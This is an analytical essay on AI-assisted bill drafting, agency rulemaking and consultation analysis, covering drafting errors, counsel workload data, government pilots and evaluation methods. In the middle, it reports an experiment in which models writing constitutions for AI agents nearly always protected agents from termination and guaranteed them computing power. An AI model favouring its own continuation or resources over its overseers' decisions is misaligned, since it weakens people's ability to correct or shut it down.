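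The US House used to settle such questions before anyone wrote a bill. Ward Hussey, its main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives before turning their answers into statutory language. Members of the tax-writing committee could first discuss the policy at a "conceptual markup", without a bill text. In the mid-1990s the committee dropped this practice and required legislative language from the start. AI drafting takes the change further, since an office can now have a complete bill without answering any of Hussey's questions.

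TaxProf Blog treats this as a workflow problem and suggests a dialogue with AI to replace some of what Hussey did. The easiest way is to tell the chatbot to list the undecided questions before writing any clauses. Models should be good at this. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) rates them as good, often excellent, at explaining legal concepts that are common in their training text, and the difference between a credit and a deduction is surely one of those. A specialised tool could add information about existing credits, but the legislator still has to say which households the money is for.

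### Existing law and definitions

General chatbots are less reliable on the current text of a particular statute, because their training text ends at some date and mixes old and new versions of a law. According to the same article, models can do poorly on specific facts unless the user supplies the material or the system retrieves it. A chatbot without search may therefore cite a section that the legislature has since repealed or renumbered. A specialised tool can search the current code and give the model the relevant sections, which makes such mistakes much less excusable.

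Retrieval does not settle where a new rule belongs. A duty to keep rented homes warm could be written in the same words in the housing code, where city inspectors would enforce it, or in lease law, where tenants would have to sue.

Definitions also involve policy choices. A bill that defines "state" as the 50 states can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* lists this error among those found in AI drafts. A specialised tool could detect that neighbouring statutes define the word more broadly. However, some legislators may want the narrow definition, so software can flag the difference but should not change it silently.

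### One word and one cross-reference

Most of a bill's force lies in its operative clauses, which create duties, powers and rights. These four are invented:

> 3(1) The landlord is responsible for keeping the heating system in working order.
>
> 3(2) The tenant is responsible for damage that the tenant causes to the heating system.
>
> 4(1) If the heating system fails, the city shall repair it within seven days of the tenant's request.
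>
> 4(2) The city shall recover the cost of the repair from the person responsible under section 3(1).

Suppose an old boiler wears out and the repair costs $3,000. Under 4(1) the city must repair it, and under 4(2) the landlord must pay. If a drafter writes "may" for "shall" in 4(1), the city can repair the boiler but doesn't have to, and a tenant in a cold flat cannot insist. If the drafter writes "may" in 4(2), the city must still do the repair but can choose not to charge the landlord. Tech Policy Press' *Bots in Congress* used the same pair of words to explain why a plausible but inexact draft is unacceptable in a legislature.

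A wrong cross-reference can do as much harm. If 4(2) refers to section 3(2), the city can recover its money only from a tenant who damaged the boiler. Nobody damaged this one, so taxpayers bear the $3,000. The original reference may also be wrong, because it makes the landlord pay even when the tenant deliberately broke the boiler. A reference to "section 3" would make whoever was at fault pay. All three versions refer to provisions that exist, so a program that only looks for missing sections would pass them all.

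A general chatbot or a tired lawyer might write any of these versions by mistake, and somebody might also write one on purpose. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* (2025) warns that AI can help produce loopholes that readers may not notice until they take effect, which it calls "microlegislation", a term from the political scientist Amy McKay.

### Amendments, dates and penalties

Many bills mainly amend existing laws. An American tax bill can consist of short instructions to strike some words and insert others, which only a specialist can follow without the full statute at hand. A chatbot working from an old version of the statute may produce an instruction to strike words that are no longer there.

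The House's Comparative Print Suite is useful because it returns an error instead of guessing where a change belongs. In 2019 the House clerk's office was developing what seems to have been its forerunner. Roll Call's *Confused by Congress bills* (2019) reported that legislative counsel's staff had access to that earlier tool and had to check its accuracy themselves. The Suite cannot check whether a change is the one the member wanted, so it could perfectly place an amendment replacing "section 3(1)" with "section 3(2)" even if the member had wanted a different change.

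A chatbot is most likely to fill a gap with whatever is usual when the gap is a date or a penalty, as with the 30-day deadline in Porto Alegre. A fine of $500 "for each day" the heating is off comes to $20,000 after 40 days, while a fine of $500 "for each violation" may stay at $500. A start date can be just as important. If the heating law applies only to leases signed after 1 January, a tenant with a long lease may wait years for its protection. A specialised tool can look up the penalties and start dates in comparable laws, which give the legislator a sensible starting point but not a reason to adopt the same terms.

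### Checking for conflicts

A new law can clash with the constitution, with another statute or with the legislature's own rules. Each needs a separate check, and it is easy to run the wrong one. Odenbach, a South Dakota legislator, has asked the chatbot Grok for first drafts of bills. In 2026 he presented a property tax bill that he had prepared with only "a little AI". Roe, a colleague on the taxation committee, asked whether he had made sure it would work within the state's tax structure. Odenbach replied that he probably should have put it through an AI "constitutional stress test", according to News From The States. Such a test might be worth doing, but Roe had asked about the tax structure, and a constitutional bill can still fail to fit it.

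The Republican Study Committee used the "Byrd Bot", a specialised tool for identifying conflicts with the Senate's Byrd Rule, for its budget plan in January 2026. The Senate's parliamentarian had ruled several Republican priorities ineligible for the party's 2025 tax and spending law under that rule. Jodey Arrington, the chairman of the House Budget Committee, told Bloomberg Government that the tool could help Republicans anticipate such challenges and draft language more likely to pass.

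Part of the rule is mechanical, since a provision with no effect on the budget fails. Another part requires judgement, because a provision can also fail if its budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its other aims. The tool can only help predict how the parliamentarian will rule on that part. It may also help a party rewrite a social policy until it looks like a budget measure, which is a political choice even though it looks like compliance. One stated aim in the plan's summary is to "preempt Democrat challenges".

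### Bills that AI helped to write

Legislators began disclosing AI-written drafts soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a member of the US House from California, introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, urging Congress to pay attention to AI. The resolution would have had no legal effect, so a drafting error could not have cost anyone money. NPR lists later, more practical cases. Clyde Vanel, a New York Assembly member, used an AI model in 2023 to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements, and Representative Ro Khanna used ChatGPT that year for portions of federal legislation. In 2024 Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona state representative, used it for part of a bill on political deepfakes.

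These politicians volunteered the information, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. A House staffer told Politico that using AI still feels taboo and that people who do it tend not to talk about it. When Representative Anna Paulina Luna drew criticism in June 2026 over an amendment summary generated with Claude, she said that AI had not written the amendment itself and that "most staff use it". When McQue surveyed the field in April, no regulations limited the use of AI to write laws or required a human drafter.

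### The load on House counsel

Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (August 2026) contains the best-known evidence on AI drafts in Congress. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the Office of the Legislative Counsel. One person who had advised the office on technology said its lawyers spent more time fixing AI drafts than they would need to write the bills from scratch. Four congressional staffers said AI use was becoming routine. The Next Web's account of the story adds that Politico found no case of either chamber voting on a bill written entirely by AI.

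The sources are close to the work and their complaint is believable, but it rests on impressions rather than measurements. The office's own figures show a heavy workload, but not how much of it comes from AI. The office prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, while members introduced only 10,564. In March 2026 the office's head, Warren Burke, reported that it had 78 attorneys and that their average experience had fallen by 22%.

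Most of the growth in bills came before chatbots. Burke had told appropriators a year earlier that members introduced 6,536 bills in the Congress of 2015 and 2016, and an accompanying chart shows 9,709 for the Congress that ended in January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release. Nearly four-fifths of the rise to 10,564 had therefore already happened. Ballou (2024), testimony from his last year leading the office, mentions a strategy for increasing its capacity that the office submitted on 1 April 2022. Average experience also fell because the office hired many new lawyers. The experts who draft bills in a field also have to train the newcomers.

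A frequently cited 72% jump in requests is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The office received 5,623 requests in the first 60 days of the current Congress, up from 3,271 in the same days of the previous one. Over the first 13 months, however, requests rose only 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239. If both sets of figures count the same kind of request, the office received about 6% fewer over the rest of that period than in the previous Congress (17,616 compared with 18,708), so the early surge was probably due to timing.

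None of this proves that AI adds little work. Counting requests gives equal weight to a clear one-page description of a policy and a 60-page chatbot draft, although the draft may take a lawyer days longer. Burke wrote in March that text from outside entities, human or computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. He was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" in the near term, which suggests that he expected most of the increase to come later. The office would have to record how each draft was made and how many hours it took before anyone could defend a percentage for AI's share of the work.

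The lawyers also have less access to AI than the people who send them drafts. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, called it an "incongruency" that members and interest groups can write with AI while counsel cannot use commercial tools. But Burke had reported in March that the office had set up a group to evaluate Microsoft Copilot for tasks such as legal research. Wilson (2026) supports, in written testimony to House appropriators, a $650,000 fund for congressional support agencies to experiment with technology. The office's share would be $50,000, about 0.3 per cent of the $18.4 million that Burke had requested for 2026.

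### Laws that do not exist

The European Parliament has a similar problem with AI-written amendments that cite laws that do not exist. Barry Andrews, an Irish member, said some colleagues clearly use AI to draft amendments, speeches and questions, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*. He understood why, given the workload, but considered these tasks "core democratic functions".

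EU laws have official numbers and sit in a public database, so a simple program without AI could look up every citation in an amendment before the member submits it, though it would not catch the misuse of a real law. Kitson (2026) reports in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* that the Parliament's administration is preparing guidelines that call for a thorough check of all AI output. Kitson adds that Chiocchetti, the secretary-general, thinks AI can also help organise large numbers of amendments.

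### Tests of AI drafting

Few researchers have tested AI on drafting itself. In 2025 Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick had ChatGPT and Grok analyse the FoRGED Act, a Senate bill to overhaul how the US armed forces buy equipment. A panel that included Senate Armed Services Committee staff examined the results. According to George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2025), AI did very well at technical drafting but was worse at predicting how interested parties would react. The panel was also troubled that the model's output did not show where its information was incomplete, and thought this might be more serious than its lack of sources. Another risk was that staff would come to prefer small adjustments to bold reforms, because AI is good at refining what already exists. These are expert opinions on one bill, and the university's summary gives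 no error counts.

Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had six families of models write constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each session, a single model played six or seven characters, including an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian, who debated and voted on the clauses. The 40 sessions produced 627 clauses, and the researchers judged that all of them made sense as law. Nearly every constitution protected agents from arbitrary termination and guaranteed them a minimum of computing power.

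The models differed a good deal in what else they included. Half of Z-AI's clauses covered freedom of thought and expression, compared with only 12% of GPT-OSS's. The models wrote provisions about humans only when the set-up mentioned humans. If ordinary drafting works the same way, the choice of chatbot could affect which subjects a bill covers, and a group that the legislator forgets to mention may get no protection. The experiment did not test whether models fit new clauses into existing law, because the imaginary community had no existing law.

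Ricaud and Galushko also measured originality by comparing the models' clauses with human constitutions and digital-rights laws. Most of the clauses applied a familiar idea to a new subject, such as collective bargaining for AI agents. Human drafters borrow in the same way, so this hardly disqualifies the clauses. But the clauses did not address what the new subject would change. For example, they treated an agent's ability to modify itself as a kind of learning, with no further analysis.

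Models have done worse on tests of related skills. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested them on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The models could consult many earlier cases, which human candidates could not, yet they often cited statutes that did not exist or applied real ones to irrelevant points. The examining committee still praised their style. Good style can make such errors harder to catch, because clumsy writing is one of the usual signs that a draft needs a closer look.

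The Congressional Research Service tested six models over two years on summaries of about 1,000 bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that the vast majority of the summaries did not meet its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop. Legis1 reports that fewer than 3% of 3,000 AI-generated summaries met the standard for accuracy. The test did not cover drafting, but a system that cannot summarise a bill reliably should not be the only one to check it. The figure also combines results from models of very different ages, since two years is a long time in this field.

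### Weak models and careless use

Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute told Politico that AI is "not capable of drafting legislation that you would want to enact into law", which seems too sweeping for current models. Most of the errors Politico's sources described can come from how people use a general chatbot. An aide who makes a one-sentence request for a bill, supplies no statutes and forwards the answer unread will get wrong citations and arbitrary choices from almost any model. A new human drafter with the same instructions and no access to the statutes would also have to guess, though a good one would probably ask questions first.

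Wrong citations are the clearest case. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with House counsel, called them "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system". Software can reduce these errors most easily, by retrieving the current statute and rejecting any reference it cannot find. The Polish exam shows that access to legal material is not enough by itself, but it tested models from 2025 or earlier. Somebody should repeat it with newer models before drawing conclusions about what AI can do now.

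Other weaknesses may last longer. A model can give different answers to the same question at different times, so two aides who give it the same instructions may get bills with different penalties. Even with better training, it cannot know about a promise that a committee chair made in a private meeting unless somebody tells it. It may also leave out what nobody mentions, as the constitutions without humans suggest, and a reader is less likely to notice a missing clause than a bad one.

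### A procedure for checking

An office that drafts bills with AI needs to check both the references and the choices in each draft. The steps below start with the least expensive and end with those that need a lawyer.

1. Before asking for any text, write the policy in plain sentences: who must do what, for whom, by when, who pays, and what happens if they don't. Have the AI list what is still undecided, and decide it.
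2. Give the model the current text of every statute the bill touches, and tell it to mark each number, date or exception that it has added on its own.
3. Look up every citation in the official database. Then read the provision at the other end and confirm that it does the job the bill needs.
4. Go through each definition, "may", "shall", deadline and penalty with the person who will sponsor the bill. Apply the amendments to the current statute and read the result as a whole.
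5. Try the text on invented cases. For the heating law these would include a worn-out boiler, a boiler that the tenant broke, and a lease signed before the law took effect.
6. Send the draft to legislative counsel with the policy description from the first step, so that the lawyers can see what the text is supposed to achieve.

An office could also check its draft by giving a model the bill's text, in a fresh conversation that does not contain the policy description, and asking it to reconstruct the reasons for the bill. The Romanian study *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* had six models do this with changes in the law, reconstructing the official reasons five times for each change. If the model reports that taxpayers will pay for worn-out boilers, either it has misread the bill or the bill has a mistake. Even a misreading is useful to know about, because a court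 might misread the bill in the same way.

Whether AI checks bills better than people do is an open question. The law professor Cary Coglianese told NPR that AI could reduce mistakes and human prejudices in lawmaking. A legislature could test this by planting errors in a set of draft bills, giving the same drafts to lawyers working alone, to an AI system working alone and to lawyers using the system, and recording what each found and how long it took. Planted errors are better for this than famous old mistakes, because a model's training data may include descriptions of the old ones.

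The scoring should count false alarms as well as errors found. Suppose the drafts contain 200 errors, of which the lawyers find 150 and the AI finds 170. If the AI also raises 400 false alarms and each takes a lawyer six minutes to dismiss, it has created 40 hours of work. The scoring should also weight errors by the harm they would do, so that naming the wrong payer counts for more than a missing comma. How many errors each finds matters less than how many they both find. If they had 140 errors in common, together they would catch 150 + 170 − 140 = 180. If they had only 125 in common, they would catch 195. An AI that noticed what lawyers tend to miss could therefore be worth using even if it found fewer errors than they did.

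## What changes when drafting becomes cheap

Suppose AI could draft a bill as well as a good lawyer for a few cents. Somebody would still have to read the text, win a majority for it and defend it in court, which would take nearly as much time and money as before. Cheap drafting would therefore matter most where a shortage of drafters had been limiting the work. It may let a legislature write more detailed laws, or let a government department replace its rules faster.

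### Longer laws and less discretion

Most laws leave details to officials. If Congress requires trucks to have safe brakes, the Department of Transportation decides what counts as safe. If Congress instead sets a stopping distance for each weight of truck, the department has little left to decide. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, expect AI to produce more laws of the second kind, shifting power from the executive to the legislature. Few members have staff with the expertise to write such laws. A language model can write about subjects from crop machinery to street lighting and work through thousands of pages at once. Sanders and Schneier think a single tool could help a legislator's office as much as several extra aides.

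Sanders and Schneier also argue that members of Congress want more detailed laws. They cite a study of US federal laws enacted between 1993 and 2014, which measured how exactly each law divided power among the agencies and officials who would carry it out. Significant laws passed under divided government, when the president's party did not control all of Congress, were 65% more complex than similar laws passed under unified government. Members who distrust a president leave the president's officials less discretion. Divided government has also become normal, with Sanders and Schneier counting 7 cases in the 34 Congresses from 1900 to 1970 and 20 in the 28 since. The Supreme Court gave Congress another reason to write detailed laws in June 2024, when it overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

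The study is good evidence that distrust leads to more detailed laws, but it ends eight years before ChatGPT, so it can't show what AI adds. Sanders and Schneier also concede that Congress often prefers vague laws because they leave the hard choices to officials. Easier drafting doesn't change that preference. It doesn't win votes either, and every added detail gives somebody a new reason to vote no. A member who supports safe brakes may oppose a stopping distance that a truck maker in the district cannot meet. And since the Supreme Court overturned Chevron, a vague law leaves more to judges, so some of the power that Congress gains by being specific would come from the courts.

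A return to divided government in 2027, which Sanders and Schneier considered a strong possibility, would test their expectations about AI. If AI matters as much as they expect, that Congress should pass more detailed laws than earlier divided Congresses did, not just more detailed laws than those passed under unified government.

### The executive moves first

A department's leaders can order it to adopt a drafting tool, and it can rewrite its own rules without a vote in Congress. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, from its AI strategy for 2026 and 2027, promises "AI-assisted rulemaking" and automated searches for outdated rules. In December 2025 the department demonstrated Gemini to more than 100 employees. ProPublica, citing records and interviews with six staff members, reported that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the work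 of writing regulations.

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, a process that can take months or years. According to meeting notes, he told colleagues that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He also told them, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ. We want good enough."

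The demonstration was less impressive than the targets. The presenter typed in a topic from the audience, and Gemini returned something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation. Another recalled the presenter calling most of what goes into the preambles of such documents "word salad". That view is risky because an agency gives its reasons in the preamble, and a court can strike down a rule whose reasons are inadequate. Drafting the rule in 20 minutes would then have saved no time. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly warned that judges can reject rules made without the required procedures as "arbitrary and capricious".

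It is harder to tell how much the department has done. A staff member told ProPublica in January that it had used AI to draft a then-unpublished aviation rule. The department had called itself the "point of the spear" of federal AI use, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one called it "a marketing thing". Other agencies seem more cautious. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, an August 2026 digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes several that use or test AI in rulemaking, mainly to handle public comments. The Treasury has gone further and reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents.

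The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used in its final documents, under a policy dated 26 August 2026. The review is a safeguard if the employee has time to do it, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff by January, including more than 100 lawyers.

The same policy has the department destroy prompts and outputs after seven days, unless staff have filed them as official records. This could cause trouble because lawsuits over rules usually start long after that. Skerry, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that a court may want to know how an agency prompted its model and how staff checked the answers. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* recommends that the officials who review an output also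 see the prompt, so that they can spot a leading question. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, had already reported concern in July that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

### Virginia and the United Arab Emirates

In July 2025 Governor Youngkin of Virginia ordered a pilot in which AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, would help trim the state's regulations and guidance. The Office of the Governor of Virginia called the pilot the first of its kind. *ORM Regulatory Modernization Highlights* (2025), from the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management, reports that by December agencies had "streamlined" more than 35% of their requirements, shortened their guidance by 49% and saved residents $1.4 billion. These figures do not show how much the AI contributed.

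Those totals cover four years, and the AI pilot existed for only the last five months. Youngkin set his original target, a 25% cut in requirements, well before the pilot, so much of the work was probably done without AI. The totals also don't measure what the public lost, because a duty to inspect a lift and a duty to file a form in triplicate may each count as one requirement.

McQue named Vulcan Technologies as Virginia's supplier and, citing the company, listed the US Department of Education as another user. She also linked Vulcan to a South Carolina campaign for deregulation. In a comment under the article, Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, denied working with the department or the campaign. He also complained that nobody had contacted the company, although McQue wrote that Vulcan did not respond. Jones did not dispute what she wrote about Virginia. Without confirmation from the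 department or the campaign, only Virginia should count as a client.

Programmes created by a governor's order also depend on the next governor. In September 2026, Youngkin's successor as governor of Virginia issued *Executive Order 22 (2026)*, which creates a task force to respond to "risks being foisted on Virginians by AI technology companies". Its tone is very different from that of the 2025 order, whatever happens to the regulatory pilot.

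The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to help write new laws and suggest changes to existing ones. At the launch, the government forecast that this would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. A fair test of that forecast would compare how long laws took from proposal to publication before and after the change. We can also learn little from the plan about the balance between legislature and executive, because the cabinet and the rulers make federal law there and the partly elected Federal National Council mainly advises. Drafting time is one of the few things that slow a law down where no elected chamber can block it.

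### Which branch gains

So far the executive branch has bolder plans than Congress, but it is less clear that it leads in access to AI tools. The Transportation Department's own chat tool reached more than 5,000 users, according to the Volpe Center, the department's research arm. The US House, with a much smaller workforce, bought 6,000 Copilot licences. The executive's advantage is that one general counsel can set a 30-day target for a whole department, an authority nobody has over 435 House members who disagree with one another.

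Sanders and Schneier could still be right about the long run, because an agency's rule may not contradict the statute behind it, however quickly the agency writes. Detailed laws would leave officials less discretion, while AI would let them write and revise rules faster within that discretion. The danger for Congress is greatest where old statutes already give an agency broad powers, since the agency can use them immediately and Congress would need a new law to stop it.

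Faster drafting can also make laws less stable, no matter who gains from it. Sanders and Schneier note that a new governing party often hurries to change as much policy as it can, and that AI could make such sweeping changes easier. Voters might get what they voted for sooner. But a railway that orders trains meant to last 30 years needs safety rules that outlast one administration, and slow drafting used to provide some of that stability by accident.

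### More text than anyone can read

Software can flood a legislature with text without using AI. In 2015 an Italian member of parliament, Roberto Calderoli, used a custom program to table over 82 million amendments to a single bill (Citino, 2023, *Bot-Legislator and AI-powered legislative processes*). The program changed punctuation and replaced words with synonyms. A sentence with ten replaceable words and six choices for each has 6¹⁰ versions, about 60 million. Voting on one amendment a minute, day and night, would have taken the chamber 156 years, but Calderoli eventually withdrew them all.

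Parliaments can handle that kind of flood because the amendments are nearly identical. The Italian Senate now uses AI to group similar proposals and flag possible obstruction, so staff can compare the substance quickly. But a language model could write 5,000 amendments that each raise a different and fairly sensible point. Grouping would then help less, and a chair could not fairly dismiss them as duplicates. Nobody has reported a case on that scale, although counsel in the US House already complain that AI drafts take up their time.

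A limit on amendments would stop legislatures from being flooded with them, but it would hurt opposition parties most, because delay is one of the few tactics available to them. *Some First Principles* proposes a gentler limit for agencies: they should generate no more text than their staff can properly check. A legislature could apply the same limit to its own offices, but it could hardly impose it on lobbyists.

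Skerry doubts that AI saves any time once people check its work. A reviewer has to verify every source in the draft and look for anything the draft omits, which may take longer than having an expert write the rule. This must be true of only some tasks. A lawyer can quickly check that a rule fits one court decision, but checking it against every relevant decision means redoing nearly all the research. Drafting offices could avoid using AI for tasks where checking the work takes as long as doing it.

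### Small provisions with one beneficiary

Suppose the heating law from the previous section gains an exemption for "buildings of more than 200 flats with a heating contract signed before 1 March 2019". If one company owns every such building in the city, the exemption benefits only that company. But the clause doesn't name the company, so a tenant who reads the bill would have no way of knowing.

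Lobbyists have always written this kind of microlegislation. AI makes it easier to produce, since a lobbyist can ask for fifty descriptions that fit one client and choose the most innocent-looking. Sanders and Schneier expect that software for analysing bills could find loopholes or create them. They give no example of a hidden provision that AI wrote, so this is only an argument for now, but it is a strong one because the motive and the method already exist.

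There is better evidence of how much damage a few words can do. In 2015 a four-word mistake in the Affordable Care Act nearly brought down the law and put health care for more than 7 million Americans at risk. In Estonia, flaws in legislation let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. These seem to have been accidents, but someone could do the same damage by adding a clause deliberately.

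The best reply also comes from the Estonian case. A member of the public had built an AI tool to check draft legislation for mistakes, and it flagged the problem. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, has since encouraged parliament to use such tools. They are good at finding inconsistencies, such as a bill that lists the same disasters nine times and omits floods from the tenth list, but less good at identifying who benefits from a clause. To catch the heating exemption, a tool would need the property register and the dates of private contracts as well as the bill. It would also have to check the clause before the vote, which is difficult if somebody adds it on the last evening.

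### Free drafting for lobbyists and everyone else

Lobbyists gain influence partly by doing legislators' work for free. According to Sanders and Schneier, researchers who compared bills across US states found that the legislatures with the fewest resources copied the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. A part-time legislator with no staff can now get a first draft from a chatbot instead. This is the most hopeful effect of easier drafting, and Priestley's work in Vermont is an example.

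The evidence shows that poorly staffed legislators need help, but not yet that AI makes them less dependent on lobbyists. Besides drafts, lobbyists bring campaign money, technical data and a promise that an industry will not fight the bill, and a chatbot provides none of these. Lobbyists can also use AI to send drafts to many more offices. AI should weaken lobbyists if legislators relied on them mainly for drafts, but it will mostly lower lobbyists' costs if access and money matter more.

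Priestley told McQue about a more specific worry among policy staff. A lobbyist could use AI to write a polished amendment and give it to a committee chair, and the text might become law without any lawyer reviewing it. Priestley did not know of any case where this had happened.

Citizens also gain, at least in principle. The Estonian who built the error-finding tool held no office in parliament and had no client. A tenants' group could now send a legislator a full bill instead of a complaint, but it would still compete for the attention of the same few people.

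### Repeating old law

Language models learn from existing laws. Law professor Ryan Calo fears that legislators who use them will save a little time but conform to past practice when they meant to depart from it. Citino also worries about rigidity, because software trained on historical data needs constant updating to keep up with new social problems. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) extends the worry to legal doctrine in general, which could become more centralised and brittle as AI agents write and interpret more of it.

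Human drafters copy too, often for good reasons. If courts have spent decades settling what "reasonable notice" means, replacing it with a new phrase invites new lawsuits. In the experiment where models wrote constitutions for AI agents, the models applied familiar ideas to new subjects, but that is weak evidence about real legislatures, where a sponsor can ask for something unusual.

Centralisation seems the more serious problem. When one state copies another's bad definition, the other 48 may still have better ones. If most states draft with the same two or three models, the same mistake could appear in dozens of laws in one session, and no legislature would have a different version to compare with its own. The models' suppliers are also private companies, often foreign ones, as Citino points out. Legislatures could reduce the risk of shared mistakes by asking several models for an approach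 that no existing law takes.

### Drafters who never learn

Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, argues for writing without AI: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." A junior lawyer who has to define "landlord" soon has to consider subtenants, housing associations and owners who live abroad, but may never think of them if handed a finished definition. An employee at the Transportation Department's demonstration got the impression that staff would in future just proofread the AI's drafts.

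The loss would show only after some years. Today's experienced drafters can spot an error in a cross-reference because they have written hundreds of cross-references themselves. If offices stop hiring beginners, nobody will replace those drafters when they retire, which is why Priestley calls the use of AI in place of entry-level lawyers "very cannibalistic". By then the decision would be hard to reverse, because the offices could neither check the AI's work nor draft without it.

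There is little evidence yet that AI has caused a loss of expertise. TaxProf Blog describes a loss of expertise in Congress that began decades earlier. By its account, committee staff numbers fell after the Republicans took control in 1994, most sharply on the tax-writing committee, and AI may be the end point of that decline. A chatbot could also help beginners learn, by explaining why an old statute uses a particular phrase or by finding faults in a trainee's draft after the senior lawyer has gone home.

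The effects of using AI in drafting depend largely on which tasks an office gives it. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested AI on first drafts of the notes that explain a bill clause by clause. Its lawyers still write the clauses, and when a note misdescribes one, that can alert them to an unclear sentence. An office that also wants AI to help with the clauses could have trainees write their own version before they see the AI's. Every year or so, it could also test whether trainees can still find errors planted in a bill without using AI.

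## Public consultation and deliberation with AI

A lawyer can check whether a clause matches its sponsor's intent, but may not know how it would affect the people it covers. Governments find this out partly by asking the public. AI can sort the replies, help a group agree on a statement, or generate opinions in place of asking people. The evidence is strongest for sorting replies and weakest for generating opinions.

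### Sorting thousands of replies

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some get more than 100,000 replies. Traditionally, analysts read some of the replies, list the themes that come up, then read the rest and record which themes each one mentions. A government team, the Incubator for AI, has built a tool called Consult that does most of this. Consult groups similar replies to produce a list of themes for each question, and officials edit and approve the list. A language model then assigns themes from the list to every reply. Officials see how often each theme came up and can open the original replies.

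Consult saves a lot of time and money. In a 2025 review of the water industry, it sorted over 50,000 replies in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results (Think Digital Partners, 2025). The tool agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other 55% of the time.

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a test of Consult on a consultation about disability benefits. Reviewers checked the themes that Consult had assigned to 70,738 answers and left 73% of the answers unchanged. Two reviewers checked each of another 17,000 answers, and they ended up with identical themes 65% of the time. Consult's F1 score, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.816 against a single reviewer, compared with 0.710 for two reviewers against each other.

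These comparisons favour the tool, because the reviewers saw its answer before giving their own. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to a reply, one reviewer adds C, and another adds D instead. F1 combines precision, the share of the tool's themes that a reviewer accepts, with recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. Here precision is 1 and recall is ⅔, so:

F1 = 2 × (1 × ⅔) ÷ (1 + ⅔) = 0.8

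The reviewers share only two of their three themes, so their F1 score with each other is 0.67. The tool scores higher, even though both reviewers thought it had missed something. This probably happened often, since reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed only 6,498. They also spent a median of 19 seconds on each answer, so automation bias could easily have influenced them. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers left 60% of replies unchanged in an earlier test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures.

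A fairer test hides the tool's answer from the reviewers. The UK Department for Transport tested its own tool both ways in its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). In the blind tests, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found (75%), and its F1 score for assigning themes was 0.75. When reviewers started from the tool's output, the figures were 90% and 0.93. The two tests used different data and the tool improved over time, so seeing the answer first explains only part of the gap. On questions that several people had coded, the tool generally agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. For counting common themes, AI is probably as good as the analysts it replaces.

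### The rare point and the strong feeling

The most useful reply to a consultation may come from only one person. Suppose the city consults on its duty to repair broken heating within seven days. Four thousand tenants write that seven days is too long. One heating engineer writes that a part for the most common boiler takes three weeks to arrive, so the city cannot obey its own law. A table of themes would put the tenants' complaint at the top and might omit the engineer's point.

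The published tests provide little evidence about such replies. When the Incubator for AI checked whether Consult ranked the themes correctly, it left out any theme that came up in fewer than 5% of answers to a question. Reviewers marked 4.5% of answers as making a point that was not on the list. The team reasonably took this as a sign that no common theme was missing, but 4.5% is over 3,000 answers, and a rare, decisive point would be among them.

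The transport ministry's tool searches separately for rare points, called "golden insights". Officials kept most of its suggestions, and by the ministry's count the tool found 90% of the insights on the final list. But officials built that list from the tool's suggestions and a random sample of replies. A reviewer who reads 200 of 10,000 replies has a 2% chance of seeing a point that appears in only one, so a rare point the tool missed would usually be left off the list and not counted as a miss.

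Tired human analysts overlook such points too, and in large consultations they sometimes read only a sample, while the software processes every reply. Officials could use a model to pick out replies claiming that a clause cannot work or would hurt a group the draft doesn't account for, and then read those in full. Checking a false alarm would take them a few minutes.

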